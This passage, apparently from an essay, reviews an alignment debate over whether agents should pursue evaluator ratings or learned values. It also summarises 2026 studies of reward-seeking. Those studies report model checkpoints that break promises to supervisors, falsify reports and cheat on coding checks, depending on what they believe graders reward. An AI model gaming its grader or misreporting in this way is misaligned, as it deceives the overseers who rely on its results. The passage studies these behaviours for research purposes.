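Shah mainly objects that the story of the two boys assumes the mother succeeds in giving her son the right value. An agent taught the wrong value pursues it as competently as Turner's other agent fools its evaluator. The mother might instead produce a boy who values difficult challenges, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward a robot for it, and so teach the robot to want pictures. Or they might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks and end up with an agent that fills the universe with quartz.

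Another participant in the discussion replied that Turner's design still has fewer ways to fail, because the agent only has to learn to want diamonds. An agent that aims at ratings is safe only if it learns to care about the right evaluator and that evaluator also withstands everything the agent can think of.

Shah doubts that the two requirements are separate. To instil the right value, trainers have to judge the model's behaviour accurately, or they will reward the wrong things. If they can do that, they already have a good evaluator. He calls this argument loose, because an evaluator might need much less accuracy to instil a value than to withstand an agent's search. Turner's case depends heavily on that difference. Judging behaviour during training is probably easier, since the model isn't yet trying to exploit the judge, but nobody in the discussion measured how much easier.

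Shah also thinks the rejected design has an advantage when people don't know what they want. If they can't decide between diamonds and sapphires, an evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them decide, whereas trainers who instil a value have to know which stone to reward. A good evaluator could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, which would make it harder to fool than one that sees only the finished plan. Shah and the other participant eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though the other participant still found instilling values more promising.

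### Who decides what counts as a trick

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked whose judgement determines whether an input is adversarial. Suppose an agent's concept of diamond differs slightly from its programmer's, and the agent finds an easy way to make things that fit its own concept. The agent sees a clever new method where the programmer sees an exploit. The agent's wish not to fool itself doesn't prevent this, because it has made no mistake by its own standard.

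In Shah's example, an agent with a huge fleet of diamond factories finds a process that saves a little energy but adds impurities. At that scale, even a saving of 0.001% matters, so the agent thinks hard about how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. As with carbon-14, Turner's argument gives the agent a reason to think carefully, but no reason to settle on the answer its programmers would have chosen.

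Byrnes also pointed out that an agent can contain an evaluator without aiming for high ratings. People's brains in a sense grade plans too, since people do what seems to them like a good idea, but only a hedonist aims at the good feeling itself. Turner agreed, which narrows the dispute a lot. He objects to agents that pursue the rating, and his critics mostly doubt that avoiding such agents makes the rest of the problem much easier.

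### Caring about what really happens

A middle position splits the evaluator into a forecast and a rule *U* that scores outcomes. Two agents could then use the same parts in different ways:

> Agent 1 wants a high *U*(predicted state after *a*)
>
> Agent 2 wants a high *U*(actual state after *a*)

Agent 1 gains from any plan that makes the forecast too optimistic. Agent 2 uses the forecast only as an estimate, so a false forecast can keep it from getting what it wants. It therefore has a reason to test its predictions and to distrust plans that seem likely to make them wrong. If both agents only scored a fixed list of plans, they would make the same choice. They behave differently only when they can investigate their own forecasts or decide where to search, which the small robot planners in the earlier experiments could not do.

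This resembles an older proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent judges predicted futures with its present evaluator. Such an agent gains nothing from altering the evaluator, because the present version still judges those futures. Turner points out that this doesn't solve his own problem. The boy who wants high ratings already judges every plan by his present model of his mother, and he still looks for plans that the model overrates.

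Agent 2 avoids that problem in its forecast, but it treats *U* as correct by definition. If *U* counts every hard, shiny stone as a diamond, the agent can fill the world with fakes without making an error by its own standard. Vivek Hebbar suggested that an agent could instead treat its whole judgement, including the scoring rule, as an approximation to some ideal standard. It could then conclude that searching widely for whatever it rates highest would turn out badly by that standard. Dai objected that he doesn't know what his own ideal standard is, so he can't say what it would mean to approximate it.

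### What evidence would help

The disagreement depends largely on how accurate grading has to be during training. Researchers could train agents with graders that make a known number of mistakes, then see whether the agents still pursue the intended task when they have new ways to fool the grader. Evidence that rough grading is enough to instil a lasting value would favour Turner. So would evidence that capable agents avoid known flaws in their own judgement without being told to, or that planners that search selectively do as well as those that search widely. Shah's objection would look stronger if values failed as often as evaluators did.

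A more basic question is whether training on grades produces models that want to do the task or models that want the grade. Turner argues that rewards change how a model thinks without necessarily becoming its goal, and his alternative relies on this claim. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable models game their grading in more sophisticated ways, but cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants the grade. A model that cheats by skipping difficult tests may only have learned a habit, without any concept of a grader. Good behaviour is also inconclusive, because a model that wants the grade will behave well whenever that earns it.

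*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two motives by changing what models believed about their graders. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because some models recognised the test. One chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write different code.

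They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. When the documents instead presented conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

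| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The method also gave sensible results on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The measure here was how much more often a model used a coding style when the grader preferred it than when the grader preferred the alternative. Training to cheat raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

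These results support Turner's warning, since the late checkpoint often followed the grader although nobody had designed it to. They are also evidence against the idea that training on grades reliably instils the intended value. But they come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The graders were also separate from the models, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent searches widely for plans that its own evaluator rates highly.

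A model might do better if it learned good values before the grading could teach it to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. They first trained it to follow a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They tested it on coding problems whose automatic checks contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

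Without the training in principles, the rate of cheating on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models with that training also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward the principles alongside the coding tasks didn't reduce the cheating. But they cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that scores points for words like "grateful". This fits Turner's view that a value can influence decisions in some situations and not in others. The results don't support his hope that an agent with good values would protect those values from later training, although a model this small may not understand its own training well enough to try.
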